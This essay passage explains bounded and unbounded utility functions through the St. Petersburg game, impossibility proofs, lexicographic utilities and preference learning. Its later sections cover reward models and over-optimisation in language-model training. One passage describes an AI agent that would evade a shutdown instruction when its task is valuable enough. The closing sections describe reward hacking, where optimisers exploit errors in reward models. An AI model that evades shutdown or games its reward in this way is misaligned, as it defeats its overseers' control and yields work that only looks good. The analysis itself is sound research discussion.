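where x is an amount of something good, such as a prize in pounds, and k is a positive number that she chooses. A prize of £k has a utility of 0.5. If k is 100, a prize of £900 has a utility of 0.9, £9,900 has 0.99 and £99,900 has 0.999. The gap below 1 is k/(x + k), which shrinks as the prize grows but never closes. A larger prize therefore always has a higher utility, whereas clipping would give every prize above some sum the same one. No prize has a utility of exactly 1, so the top of this scale is a limit and not an outcome.

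To cover losses as well, she can use ½ + x/(2(|x| + k)), which equals 0.5 when she neither gains nor loses and approaches 0 as her losses grow. Utility functions like these are called bounded because they never go above one fixed number or below another.

Unlike rescaling, applying the curve changes the relative distances between utilities. If she applies it, with k = 1, to the utilities she already has for the hotel, the coast and the mountains, her 0, 0.6 and 1 become 0, 0.375 and 0.5. The coast's utility is now 75% of the way from the hotel's to the mountains', although she told the questioner that a 60% chance of the mountains was as good as the coast. The curve is therefore suitable only for a quantity, such as money or years of life, whose utility she has not yet measured.

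### A judgement about outcomes nobody has seen

The choice of k determines how much risk she will take for a larger prize. She is indifferent between £a for certain and a chance p of £b, with nothing otherwise, when

p = u(a)/u(b) = (a/b) × (b + k)/(a + k).

Suppose she can swap a sure £900 for a chance of £9,900. To make the swap worthwhile, she needs a 91% chance if k is 100, but only about 17% if k is 10,000. As k grows further, the chance she needs approaches 9.1%, at which the two options pay the same on average.

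These curves are hard to tell apart using only small prizes. The table adds another bounded curve, 1 − e^(−x/50), which has the same curvature relative to its slope as x/(x + 100) at zero but approaches 1 much faster.

| Chance she needs | x/(x + 100) | x/(x + 10,000) | 1 − e^(−x/50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| To swap £1 for a chance of £2 | 50.495% | 50.005% | 50.500% |
| To swap £900 for a chance of £9,900 | 91% | 17% | All but 1 in 66 million |

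Suppose a questioner measures her point of indifference for the small prizes, and each answer is typically off by five percentage points. He would need about 400 independent answers for the difference between the first two curves to reach two standard errors, and about four million for the difference between the first and third.

He could ask about large prizes directly, but she has never had £9,900 to spend on a holiday and would be relying on her imagination. This is Goodman's riddle again, because many curves fit the choices she has made but differ on those she hasn't. Keeping the curve between 0 and 1 doesn't help her choose among them, since all three curves in the table stay within that range.

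### The St. Petersburg game

The oldest argument for a bound comes from a gambling game. A player tosses a coin until it lands heads, and wins £2 if that happens on the first toss, £4 if on the second, £8 if on the third, and so on. The nth prize is £2ⁿ and has a probability of 1/2ⁿ, so each of the infinitely many possible prizes adds £1 to the average payout, which is therefore infinite. But the player wins £8 or less in seven games out of eight, and few people would give up their savings to play.

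With the curve x/(x + k), the expected utility of the game is the sum of 1/(2ⁿ + k) over all n, which is finite. The game is as good as a sure £6.60 if k is 100 and a sure £12.80 if k is 10,000, so making k a hundred times larger less than doubles the game's value.

An unbounded curve can also give this game a finite value. If utility is the logarithm of the prize, the game is worth exactly £4. But if the nth prize is instead e raised to the power 2ⁿ, its utility is 2ⁿ and the game's expected utility is infinite again. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, trace this observation back at least to Karl Menger in 1934. Any utility function without an upper limit is vulnerable to a similar game.

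An infinite expected utility causes problems for choosing between options. Suppose a player has finished one St. Petersburg game, with prizes in units of utility, and won a million. A new game has infinite expected utility, so she would swap her million for it, and she would do the same whatever she had won. But before the first game begins, the two games are identical, so she has no reason to prefer the second. Beckstead and Thomas describe this as a violation of a dominance principle, which says that if one option is better than every possible outcome of another, it must be better than that other option.

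### The bound in Savage's axioms

Leonard Savage's theory of choice without given probabilities requires bounded utility. Wakker (1993), in *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models*, recounts that Savage had not foreseen this when he published his axioms in 1954. Savage and the decision theorist Peter Fishburn discovered it later, and Kenneth Arrow found the same result for a similar system.

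Savage's theory requires a person to be able to rank all acts, where an act assigns an outcome to every way the world might turn out. If utility has no upper limit, some acts are St. Petersburg games, and Wakker knows of no sensible way to rank all such acts. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem avoids this problem when each lottery has finitely many outcomes, because every lottery's expected utility is then finite.

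Savage's bound is therefore weak evidence about how good outcomes can be. It follows from requiring a complete ranking of acts, and Wakker relaxes that requirement while keeping Savage's other axioms. He requires a ranking only of acts with finite expected utility, which he identifies by a condition on preferences. For such an act, cutting off the outcomes above a high enough level changes the expected utility by as little as we like. Normal distributions meet this condition, although they have no upper limit. The St. Petersburg game does not, because the outcomes above any cut-off still contribute an infinite amount to its expected utility.

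Fishburn's *Unbounded Expected Utility* (1975) gives axioms that allow an unbounded utility function as long as every lottery considered has a finite expected utility. *Utility need not be bounded*, an online essay, attributes the boundedness requirement to the way the standard axioms treat infinite games, and revises Savage's system to allow unbounded utilities as well as everything his axioms already allow.

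### A proof without utilities

Paul Christiano's *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* (2022) argues for a bound using only preferences. The proof requires an infinite list of prizes in which the first is better than nothing, and a fair coin toss between nothing and the next prize is always better than getting the current prize for certain. Anyone with an unbounded utility function can construct such a list by choosing each prize to be more than twice as far above nothing in utility as the one before.

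Now consider a lottery L with a 1/2 chance of nothing, a 1/4 chance of the first prize, a 1/8 chance of the second, a 1/16 chance of the third, and so on. We improve every part of it:

1. Replace "nothing" with a coin toss between nothing and the first prize. This is an improvement.
2. Replace the first prize with a coin toss between nothing and the second prize, the second with a toss between nothing and the third, and so on down the list. Each replacement is an improvement.
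3. Add up the new chances. Every part of the lottery now gives nothing half the time, so the total chance of nothing is 1/2. The first prize comes only from step 1, with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. The second has probability 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8, and the third 1/16.

These are the chances we began with. If improving every part of a lottery improves the whole, L is better than itself, which is impossible. The proof doesn't assume that the person can compare every pair of lotteries or that her preferences are transitive. A bounded utility function avoids this contradiction because the list of prizes has to end. If the first prize has a utility of 0.01 and winning nothing has a utility of 0, at most six more prizes fit below 1.

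If outcomes can be arbitrarily bad as well as arbitrarily good, Christiano shows that an even weaker principle fails, namely that a mixture is better than nothing if all its parts are, and worse than nothing if all its parts are. Take a lottery with a 1/2 chance of utility 1, a 1/4 chance of −3, a 1/8 chance of 9, a 1/16 chance of −27, and so on. The contributions to expected utility are 0.5, −0.75, 1.125, −1.69, 2.53 and so on. If we pair the first with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on, every part is worse than nothing. If we leave the first on its own and pair the second with the third, the fourth with the fifth, and so on, every part is better than nothing. The principle therefore implies that the same lottery is both worse and better than nothing.

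### Restricting the lotteries

Both proofs use lotteries with infinitely many outcomes. A person could refuse to consider such lotteries. Christiano replies with the example of parents deciding how to raise a child. If the child may face any of infinitely many decisions, the parents' decision already has infinitely many possible outcomes. A person could also insist, as several readers of the essay suggested, that extreme outcomes are always improbable enough to keep the average finite. Christiano replies that he thinks his actual beliefs about the number of happy people in the universe have the same structure as a St. Petersburg game.

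In *The unexpected value of the future*, Wilkinson (2022) makes a similar claim about the total value of humanity's future. He begins with the Pasadena game, in which the nth outcome has a probability of 1/2ⁿ and a value of 2ⁿ/n if n is odd or −2ⁿ/n if n is even. Multiplying each value by its probability gives the terms 1, −1/2, 1/3, −1/4, …. These add up to about 0.69 in that order, but to 0 if we repeatedly take one positive term and then four negative ones. We can get any total by reordering the terms, so the game has no particular expected value. Any option that carries even a tiny chance of such a game has no expected value either.

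It is doubtful whether anyone faces such a chance. Wilkinson suggests that we might know that nobody will ever play the Pasadena game, or might reasonably give it a probability of zero. His main argument concerns the period after our evidence runs out. He suggests one model of that period, in which separate clusters of civilisation reproduce. He says we do not know this model to be wrong, and argues from it that our evidence supports a probability distribution whose average is undefined. The argument depends on a model of a very distant period, but it shows that someone with unbounded utilities must make a substantial assumption about probabilities where she has no data. A bounded utility function would give every option an expected utility whatever those probabilities were. Wilkinson counts this in favour of such functions, though he prefers to extend expected value theory to compare the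 troublesome options.

### The price of a ceiling

Beckstead and Thomas begin their case against bounds with a dying woman who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for ten years with a probability of 0.999, then 100 years with a probability of 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by only 0.1%, so it seems well worth taking. But after 50,000 trades, her chance of getting any extra years is less than one in 10²¹.

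If she accepts every trade, Beckstead and Thomas call her reckless, because she gives up a sure good for an arbitrarily small chance of a larger one. If she refuses some trade no matter how large the new prize is, she is timid. They show that any way of valuing such options must be reckless, timid or intransitive. For someone who maximises expected utility, being timid is the same as having a utility function with an upper limit.

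Suppose she uses the curve x/(x + k) with k at 100 years. She accepts five trades, which leave her with a 99.5% chance of 100,000 years, and then stops. If k is 10,000 years, she accepts seven and has a 99.3% chance of ten million years. Either result looks excellent overall, but her refusal of the next trade is a problem. With k at 100, a life of 100,000 years has a utility of 0.999001. No prize has a utility above 1, so she would refuse any trade that multiplies her chance by 0.999, even for a trillion years or 10⁸⁰ years.

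A slight drop in the chance of 100,000 years might be considered serious, so Beckstead and Thomas construct a case in which she loses very little. A machine has a 10% chance of switching on, and if it does, it saves 1,000 lives. An engineer can modify it to save 10,000 lives in 99% of the cases in which it switches on and 999 in the other 1%. Each further modification multiplies the larger number by ten and reduces the smaller by one. After 1,000 modifications, the machine saves 10¹⁰⁰³ lives with a probability of 9.9% and otherwise saves nobody. Someone who approves of every modification has to prefer this to the original machine, even if she wants to be timid. With k at 100 lives, she would refuse the seventh modification, giving up a rise from a billion lives to ten billion because of one life in the 1% case.

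A ceiling also makes her choices depend on things she cannot affect. Suppose a distant galaxy has a 50% chance of containing a million happy people. One project would create a billion billion happy lives here, but only if those people exist. Another has a 1 in 10,000 chance overall of creating a million happy lives here, and can succeed only if the distant galaxy is empty. With k at 100 lives, a million distant people would already put the world so near the ceiling that the first project adds at most 0.00005 to expected utility. The second adds about 0.0001, so she should choose it, even though the first offers far more lives with a far higher probability and neither project affects the people in the other galaxy.

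A ceiling also doesn't keep her from betting on remote possibilities. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians report a long and happy past but can't quite rule out that an earlier generation forged the records. Suppose k is 100 good lives and the records show a trillion. A project that does as much good as another billion lives raises utility by about 10⁻¹³. A second project does as much good as ten lives, but only if the records are forged and the true total is 100, in which case it raises utility by 0.024. Even if the chance of forgery is one in a billion, the second project's expected gain in utility is more than 200 times that of the first.

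The two-sided curve has the opposite effect for bad outcomes. With k at £100, she would accept up to a 91% chance of losing £9,900, with no loss otherwise, to avoid a certain loss of £900. Near the floor, making a disaster ten times worse barely lowers its utility. Beckstead and Thomas find a lower limit even harder to believe than an upper one, since further years of misery don't seem to become less bad. Their objection is convincing for the suffering of separate people but less convincing for money, because somebody who has lost everything she owns cannot lose much more.

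All these cases depend on where the ceiling begins to matter, and the arguments for a bound don't settle where that is. St. Petersburg games and impossibility proofs are equally harmless whether k is 100 or 10¹⁰⁰. Weitzman's floor under consumption had the same drawback, because it made the average finite but the answer still depended on where the floor was set. Christiano also doubts that people are free to reject unbounded utilities, since these describe what they prefer. If a person would accept each of the devil's trades, adopting a bound to avoid a contradiction changes her preferences instead of measuring them.

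### Utilities beyond the real numbers

Another response is to give up the continuity axiom, which guarantees a matching gamble for any outcome that ranks between two others. Someone who rejects it can hold that no amount of one good makes up for any loss of a greater one. A single real number can't express this ranking, because real numbers have the Archimedean property, which means that enough copies of any positive number, however small, will exceed any other number.

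A lexicographic utility uses a list of numbers instead. We compare two options on the first number and look at the second only if the first numbers are equal, much as a dictionary orders words by first letter, then by second. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) applies this to an AI agent that should obey an instruction to shut down. If the agent adds a value for obeying to a value for finishing its task, evading the shutdown becomes worthwhile when the task is valuable enough. The paper therefore puts obedience first and the task second, so that no task can outweigh obedience.

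Such a ranking puts great weight on tiny probabilities. If one plan is more likely to disobey an instruction by even one in a billion, the agent must reject it, however bad the other plan is in other respects. The second number matters only when the chances are exactly equal, which is rare for real plans. The traveller had the same difficulty with maximin and its tie-break, which made her minimise her probability of death regardless of everything else.

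An infinitely good outcome raises the same problem from the other side. Beckstead and Thomas show that, given some weak assumptions, a reckless person must prefer any chance of an infinite payoff, however small, to any certain finite payoff. She could return to pursuing ordinary goods only if she had proof that the infinite payoff was impossible.

Extended numbers don't solve the St. Petersburg problem either. Christiano notes that his contradictions still arise with them, since the proof is about preferences and doesn't use the real numbers. The contradictions go away if each place in the list is bounded, because the prizes then can't keep doubling in any of them. Lexicographic utilities can express the view that some things outrank others, but anyone who uses them must still choose between bounds and the paradoxes.

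A related proposal keeps utilities as ordinary numbers but gives almost no weight to outcomes in the extreme tails of a lottery. Beckstead and Thomas consider a version with a threshold of 0.00001. A person who follows it ignores a 0.00001 chance of any prize but will give up any sure good for a 0.000011 chance of a large enough prize, even though the second bet is hardly more sensible than the first.

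### Whether the theory should cover extremes

Maurice Allais produced his counterexamples to the utility theory of Oskar Morgenstern and John von Neumann by combining very large prizes with very small probabilities or very small differences. In "Some Reflections on Utility", Morgenstern protested that the theory was not meant for such extreme cases. Adrian Piper, in *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality*, agrees that Morgenstern and von Neumann did not intend their axioms to apply universally, but argues that the theory contains no way to rule out the extreme cases.

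If Morgenstern is right, nobody needs to choose between a bounded and an unbounded curve. The traveller can measure utilities for holidays she might plausibly take, use them to choose among those holidays, and say nothing about 10⁸⁰ years of life. Most people use the standard gamble this way, and it works well. Piper's objection matters when somebody has to decide whether a case is extreme. A polar voyage at odds of 1 in 500 is probably within the method's range, and a one in a million risk of shipwreck may not be, but the axioms apply equally to both. Someone who limits the theory's use therefore has to find the limit outside the axioms, just as she would have to find k.

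### Where a limited scale should be steepest

Some economists have tried to derive the curve's shape from evolution. They suppose that a creature's sense of value has only a limited number of levels, and ask where natural selection would place them. In a simple model that goes back to Arthur Robson in 2001, a creature repeatedly chooses between two options whose payoffs are independent draws from the same distribution. It takes the better option if the payoffs fall in different levels, and guesses if they fall in the same one.

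Suppose there are n levels, and a payoff lands in level i with probability pᵢ. The chance that the creature has to guess is

p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ².

If a payoff is more likely to land in one level than in another, moving a little probability from the more likely level to the less likely one makes this sum smaller. The sum is therefore smallest when all the levels are equally likely, and the creature then guesses in only 1/n of its choices.

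If we number the levels in equal steps from 0 to 1, the utility of a payoff is roughly the proportion of payoffs below it. With many levels, this becomes the cumulative distribution function F(x), the probability of a payoff no greater than x. Its slope is the probability density, so the curve is steepest where payoffs are most common. It also stays between 0 and 1, even if payoffs have no upper limit.

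Suppose payoffs have an exponential distribution with a mean of 100. If the creature has ten levels, each 100 wide except for an open one at the top, it has to guess in 46% of its choices. With ten equally likely levels, the best arrangement, it guesses in 10%. But this arrangement puts every payoff above 230 in the top level, so the creature cannot tell a payoff of 300 from one of a million. Even with 1,000 equally likely levels, the top one begins at about 690.

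The model counts all mistakes equally, but a creature that confuses 300 with a million loses far more than one that confuses 50 with 51. In 2009 Nick Netzer considered what happens if selection minimises the average loss instead. If payoffs have density f and a level has width w, two payoffs both land in that level with probability (fw)². They differ by w/3 on average, and guessing between them loses half of that, so the level adds f²w³/6 to the average loss. With g levels per unit of payoff, w is 1/g and the loss per unit is f²/(6g²). The total is smallest when adding a level anywhere would reduce it by the same amount, which requires f²/g³ to be constant. So g, and with it the slope of the curve, is proportional to f^(2/3).

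Netzer's criterion still makes the curve steepest where payoffs are common, but it leaves more of the scale for the extremes. With the same exponential payoffs, the curve changes from 1 − e^(−x/100) to 1 − e^(−x/150). Payoffs above 500, which occur 0.7% of the time, get 0.7% of the scale under Robson's criterion and 3.6% under Netzer's.

The curve x/(x + k) is the cumulative distribution function for payoffs whose chance of exceeding x is k/(x + k). In these models, a creature with such payoffs would minimise its mistakes by using this curve, and k would be its median payoff. The traveller could estimate k from her record, since a few extreme outcomes hardly move a median. But this distribution has such a heavy tail that the average payoff is infinite. Netzer's criterion then fails, because the expected loss from confusing payoffs within the top level is infinite however many levels there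 are.

In 2007 Luis Rayo and Gary Becker applied a similar idea to happiness, assuming that it has a minimum and a maximum and that people cannot detect small differences in it. Under these assumptions, the best happiness function is steepest around the result a person can expect in her current circumstances, and it shifts when those circumstances change.

These models favor one curve over another because it is better at telling common outcomes apart. A shipwreck, however dreadful, gets very little of the scale because it is rare, so anyone who used such a curve to weigh risks would treat it as hardly worse than the worst ordinary holiday. The models may be more useful for explaining human intuition. If people's sense of value developed in this way, they should find it hard to feel any difference between 10¹⁰ and 10⁸⁰ years of happy life, and their feeling that the difference is small would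 be poor evidence that it is small.

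## Learning utilities from comparisons

A person can choose a utility curve for money or years of life before answering any questions. Holidays and chatbot answers have no such quantity to put into a curve, so researchers estimate their utilities from people's choices. These choices provide good information about outcomes that people find hard to choose between, but much less about outcomes that are far better or worse than the rest.

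### Mistakes as a measure of distance

Researchers usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which infers the strength of a preference from how often people make mistakes. In its simplest form, a person picks A over B with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−d)),

where d is the utility of A minus the utility of B. Her mistakes supply the unit, since a gap of 1 is the difference at which she picks the better outcome 73% of the time.

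Suppose a questioner asks the traveller 100 times whether she prefers the mountains to the coast, and she picks the mountains 73 times. The gap that makes this record most likely is ln(73/27), or about 1. If she picks the mountains 99 times, it is ln(99/1), or about 4.6. Larger gaps soon become hard to distinguish:

| Gap | Chance of picking the better outcome | Chance of picking it 100 times out of 100 |
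|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | Almost 0 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 51% |
| 7 | 99.9% | 91% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 99.5% |

With 100 comparisons, a questioner can estimate a utility gap of 1 with a standard error of about 0.23. Estimating a gap of 7 as precisely would take about 21,600 comparisons, because nearly all of them would have the same result.

He can do better with a ladder of intermediate outcomes. If a bad holiday and a wonderful one differ by 14, with intermediate outcomes 1 apart, 100 comparisons at each step estimate the total gap with a standard error of about 0.84. If he instead made all 1,400 comparisons between the two ends, only about one such set in 900 would contain a mistake. But the ladder works only if gaps add up as the model assumes, and the traveller has no intermediate outcomes between her mountain tour and a holiday unlike any she knows.

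### When the best fit is infinite

If the traveller picks the mountains over the hotel 100 times out of 100, a larger utility gap always makes that record slightly more likely, so the best-fitting gap is infinite. *Regularization in Paired Comparison Models via Pseudo-Games and Phantom Players* (2026) cites Ford's 1957 condition for all the estimates to be finite. For every way of dividing the outcomes into two groups, each group must contain an outcome that was chosen at least once over an outcome in the other.

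The outcomes at the ends of a utility scale are the most likely to break this condition, because one holiday may win all its comparisons and another may lose all of them. If the traveller never makes a mistake, every gap is infinite and her answers give only a ranking.

Statisticians usually solve the problem with a prior or a penalty that makes very large scores less plausible. *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (2022) explains that the plain best fit already amounts to using a strange prior, which puts almost all its weight on arbitrarily large scores. The prior the paper uses instead has the same effect as adding two imaginary contests for each outcome against an average opponent, one won and one lost. A ridge penalty, which grows with the square of each score, has the same effect as a normal prior.

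The choice matters a good deal when the record has no upsets. For two outcomes, one of which has won all 100 comparisons, the most probable gaps are:

| Prior on each score | Estimated gap | Predicted chance of another win |
|---|---|---|
| One imaginary win and one loss | 4.8 | 99.2% |
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 3.9 | 98.0% |
| Normal, standard deviation 10 | 7.8 | 99.96% |
| Normal, standard deviation 100 | 12.0 | 99.9994% |

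The predictions differ by less than two percentage points, but the largest gap is three times the smallest. Suppose the traveller has compared the coast and the mountains only with the hotel. She picked the coast over the hotel 99 times out of 100, and the mountains over the hotel every time. If the hotel is set at 0 and the mountains at 1, the coast's utility is about 0.58 when the prior's standard deviation is 10 and about 0.38 when it is 100. Given a choice between sending her to the coast and offering her a 50–50 gamble between the hotel and the mountains, a researcher with the narrower prior would choose the coast, while one with the wider prior would choose the gamble.

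The order is much less sensitive than the magnitudes. Yan (2014), in *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails*, made the estimates finite by slightly perturbing the data, and found in numerical studies that the ranking hardly depended on the size of the perturbation. The magnitudes can depend even on how the scores are expressed. *Ranking with multiple types of pairwise comparisons* (2022) points out that the most probable score changes if the statistician maximises over the score's exponential instead of the score itself.

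A person who merely disliked the hotel a good deal would give the same 100 answers as one who would accept no risk of it for any benefit, so an infinite estimate does not show that she thinks one outcome infinitely better. Designers of learning systems face a similar difficulty when they do want to forbid an outcome. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a cancer treatment program that should avoid a patient's death whatever the other consequences. An infinite penalty breaks the standard algorithms, so the designer has to pick an arbitrary finite one.

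### Whether the gap is a utility

Suppose the traveller picks the coast over the hotel 95% of the time and the mountains over the coast 88% of the time. The gaps are about 3 and 2, so the coast is 3/5 of the way from the hotel to the mountains, which is also where her standard gambles put it. If the two methods always agreed, nobody would need to ask about gambles.

Scores fitted to someone's comparisons can serve as utilities for gambles if the chance of a mistake depends only on the difference between the two outcomes' gamble utilities. There is no general reason to expect this. Someone who judges by eye which of two jars holds more money might confuse £100 with £200 as often as £1,000 with £2,000, so that the fitted scores follow the logarithm of the amount. A researcher who took these scores for utilities would predict that a 50–50 gamble between £100 and £400 is worth £200 to her. But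 if she is indifferent to risk, it is worth £250, because the scores reflect how well she tells amounts apart by eye rather than her attitude to gambles.

Mistaken choices also depend on how easy the two outcomes are to compare. The traveller will always prefer a week at the coast with free breakfast to the same week without it, so the estimated utility gap is infinite even though the improvement is tiny. The same problem arose with Whitfill and Slocum's example of a spelling mistake, which nearly everyone wants removed. The traveller may hesitate far longer between a city and the coast, because each is better in several ways.

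A small gap can also come from circular preferences. If she always picks A over B, B over C and C over A, the best fit gives all three the same score. It therefore predicts that she is equally likely to pick either option in a pair, although she always picks the same one.

A questioner can avoid most of these problems by including lotteries among the options. He varies the chance of the mountains until she picks the lottery and the coast equally often, and takes that chance as the coast's utility. He then needs to assume only that she has no bias between a certain outcome and a lottery of equal utility. He doesn't need to know how quickly her mistakes disappear as the chance moves away from that point. But this method is the standard gamble again, which requires people to judge probabilities well, and for distant outcomes those probabilities are very small.

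### What people reveal when they are unsure

Some ordinary decisions are already gambles. In *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, Laidlaw and Russell (2021) consider a doctor who must decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. We can rescale her losses so that treating a healthy patient has a loss of c and failing to treat a sick one has a loss of 1 − c. If the probability of a heart attack is q, her expected loss is (1 − q)c if she treats the patient and q(1 − c) if she doesn't, so she should treat when q is at least c.

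Her decisions therefore reveal c, the risk at which she begins to treat. If she treats patients with a 3% risk but not those with a 1% risk, c lies between 0.01 and 0.03, so she considers a missed heart attack between 32 and 99 times as bad as needless treatment. A doctor who always knew who was having a heart attack would treat exactly those patients, whatever her c. Laidlaw and Russell prove that an observer cannot identify c from any number of such decisions.

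The number of decisions the observer needs is proportional to 1/(pε), where ε is the precision he wants and p is the density of cases near the threshold. If risks are evenly spread between 0 and 1, finding c to within 0.01 takes on the order of 100 decisions. The utilities of very bad outcomes are harder to learn. A doctor who thinks a missed heart attack is 999 times as bad as needless treatment has a threshold of 1 in 1,000, and one who thinks it is 9,999 times as bad has a threshold of 1 in 10,000. The observer can tell these doctors apart only from their decisions about patients whose risk falls between the two thresholds, and fewer than one patient in 1,000 has such a risk.

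Laidlaw and Russell also show that an observer can sometimes recover c exactly from a doctor who decides badly, for example because she ignores some of the test results. However, they assume that the observer knows the true risks and that her mistakes are of this kind. If she instead believes every small risk is twice its true size, she will start treating when the true risk is half her threshold, and the observer will conclude that she fears missed heart attacks about twice as much as she does.

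### Demonstrations

An observer can also learn about a person's utilities from their behaviour in a task with several steps. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, assume that the observer knows how much each step pays and wants to learn the person's utility for the total. In their example, someone chooses between €50 for certain and a risky option that pays €150 or nothing. Lazzati and Metelli expect most people to take the €50 if they have earned nothing so far, but to take the risk if they already have €1,000.

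Each such choice gives only an inequality. Suppose the risky option pays €150 half the time and nothing otherwise, and set the utility of €150 at 1 and of nothing at 0. If a person with no earnings takes the €50 instead, its utility is at least 0.5, but it could be 0.51 or 0.99. An observer who picks the wrong number from this range may predict her behaviour wrongly when the odds or payoffs change. He can narrow the range by watching her in several environments, much as a questioner would by offering her a series of gambles. If she still takes the €50 when the risky option pays 60% of the time, but not when it pays 70% of the time, the utility lies between 0.6 and 0.7.

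If no step involves chance, the utility function has no effect on behaviour, because the person takes the largest total. Lazzati and Metelli set the ends of the scale themselves rather than inferring them from behaviour. They assume that each step gives a reward between 0 and 1, so a task of H steps has a known maximum total of H, and they fix the utility of 0 at 0 and of H at H. This is harmless within the task, but the demonstrations provide no information about the utility of a total above H.

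The people observed so far knew what they wanted, but the traveller is still finding out, as is someone who tries films of every kind before settling on thrillers. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies what an observer can infer about such a person's preferences when she sees her own payoffs but he sees only her actions. It first assumes only that she has no regret in the long run, meaning that her average loss compared with taking the single best option every time shrinks to zero.

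Under this assumption, the observer can learn which option is best but not how much better it is. If she goes to the mountains every year, the mountains could be worth 1 and everything else 0, or all her options could be equally good. She has no regret in either case and behaves identically. However long the observer watches, the utilities he predicts must be wrong by a fixed amount in at least one of the two cases. But he can predict a good option by naming whatever she did last time, and his total loss is at most 1 more than hers.

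The observer can learn more if the chooser keeps picking worse options at a rate that reflects their value. In their other model, Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that she picks each option with probability proportional to e^(βu), where u is her current estimate of its utility and β is known, and that her estimates approach the truth. The observer can then recover the differences in utility from the logarithms of how often she picks each option.

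This is the Bradley–Terry model for more than two options, and it has the same weakness. The bound on the observer's error is inversely proportional to the probability of the option the chooser picks least often, so it becomes very loose if she almost never picks one of them. It doesn't apply until she has tried every option at least once. It also requires her to keep making mistakes after she knows what she prefers, although someone who is learning would be expected to make fewer over time.

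### Scores for unfamiliar outcomes

None of these methods assigns a utility to an outcome that nobody has chosen, rejected or compared. Researchers estimate those utilities by fitting a function of the outcomes' features. Suppose a program predicts the traveller's utilities partly from hours of sunshine, and all her past holidays had between 2 and 10 hours a day. She preferred the sunnier ones, so the program adds points for each hour. It then scores a midsummer polar voyage, with 24 hours of sunshine a day, above every holiday she has taken. A function that peaks at 12 hours might fit her answers equally well, which makes this another case of Goodman's riddle.

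A reward model, the program that scores answers when developers train a language model on human preferences, works in much the same way. A language model turns each question and answer into a long list of numbers, and a final layer multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. Training adjusts the whole model until its scores fit people's comparisons under the Bradley–Terry model. The scores have no upper or lower limit. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) identifies two weaknesses of this design: the model gives a single score without indicating its uncertainty, and it can reward features that only happened to accompany good answers.

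The developers use the score to choose or train for the highest-scoring answers, so these errors may matter more than if they only scored typical ones. An answer can score highly because it is good or because the model has overrated it. Suppose quality and error are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The best-scoring of 1,000 answers then has an average score of about 4.6, half from quality and half from error. Its quality is still 2.3 standard deviations above average, but the score makes that gain look twice as large.

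Choosing the highest-scoring of 1,000 answers gains almost nothing when the error in the scores is heavy-tailed. If the error has a Pareto distribution with a minimum of 1 and a tail index of 1.5, the largest of the 1,000 errors is typically around 100. That is much larger than the differences in quality, so the chosen answer is only about 0.02 standard deviations better than average. Choosing from a few answers would be better, because quality would sometimes determine which one scored highest.

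### Over-optimisation in experiments

Researchers call it over-optimisation when the score keeps rising while quality stalls or falls. To measure it, they need to know the true quality, so they often use a large reward model in place of human judges. They call its scores the gold reward and use them to train a smaller proxy. Using this method, Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in 2023 that the gold reward at first grew with the square root of the distance between the optimised model and the original one, then declined. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that the problem persists in methods that train directly on preferences and in those that only select among finished answers.

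The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's new probability to its old one, averaged over the new model's answers. The conventional formula for picking the best of N answers gives a KL divergence of ln N − (N − 1)/N, or about 5.9 for the best of 1,000.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much selection developers can apply with a given number of comparisons. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had between 0.6 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on up to 300,000 comparisons of answers to 1,000 prompts and tested them on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each. For each proxy, they found the amount of selection that gave the highest gold reward.

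This peak grew very slowly as the number of comparisons increased. For the smallest proxy and error-free comparisons, a straight line against the square root of the logarithm of that number explained 99.2% of the variation. A line against the plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the two forms are hardly distinguishable for that proxy. A line against the number itself explained only 57.1%. For the larger proxies, statistical tests favoured the square-root form. The peak also grew slowly when random errors reversed about a third of the comparisons.

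Their theory explains why. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and even someone who knew exactly which was best could gain only as much as the best of 2M draws. If the gold reward has a normal distribution with standard deviation σ and every answer is relevant to every prompt, the gain is at most

σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2M)}),

where K is the permitted KL divergence. With K large, 600 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.8 standard deviations, and 300,000 allow 5.2. Increasing K much beyond the logarithm of M brings no further gain in this limit, and in practice it gives the optimiser more room to exploit the proxy's errors.

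Under the normal distribution, extremely good and extremely bad answers are so rare that they hardly affect the average, but someone worried about the ends of the scale cannot assume this. The gold reward is also only a larger model's score, so it may make some of the same errors as the proxy. The experiment would then count those errors as quality.

### Heavy-tailed errors

Developers often subtract a KL penalty from the score to keep the new model close to the original. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) showed that this can fail if the reward model's error has a heavy tail. For example, suppose the error again has a Pareto tail with an index of 1.5, so the original model gives an answer with an error above a million once in a billion times. The new model gives such an answer once in 1,000 times and otherwise behaves as before. Its average score rises by at least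 1,000, but its KL divergence from the original is only about 0.013.

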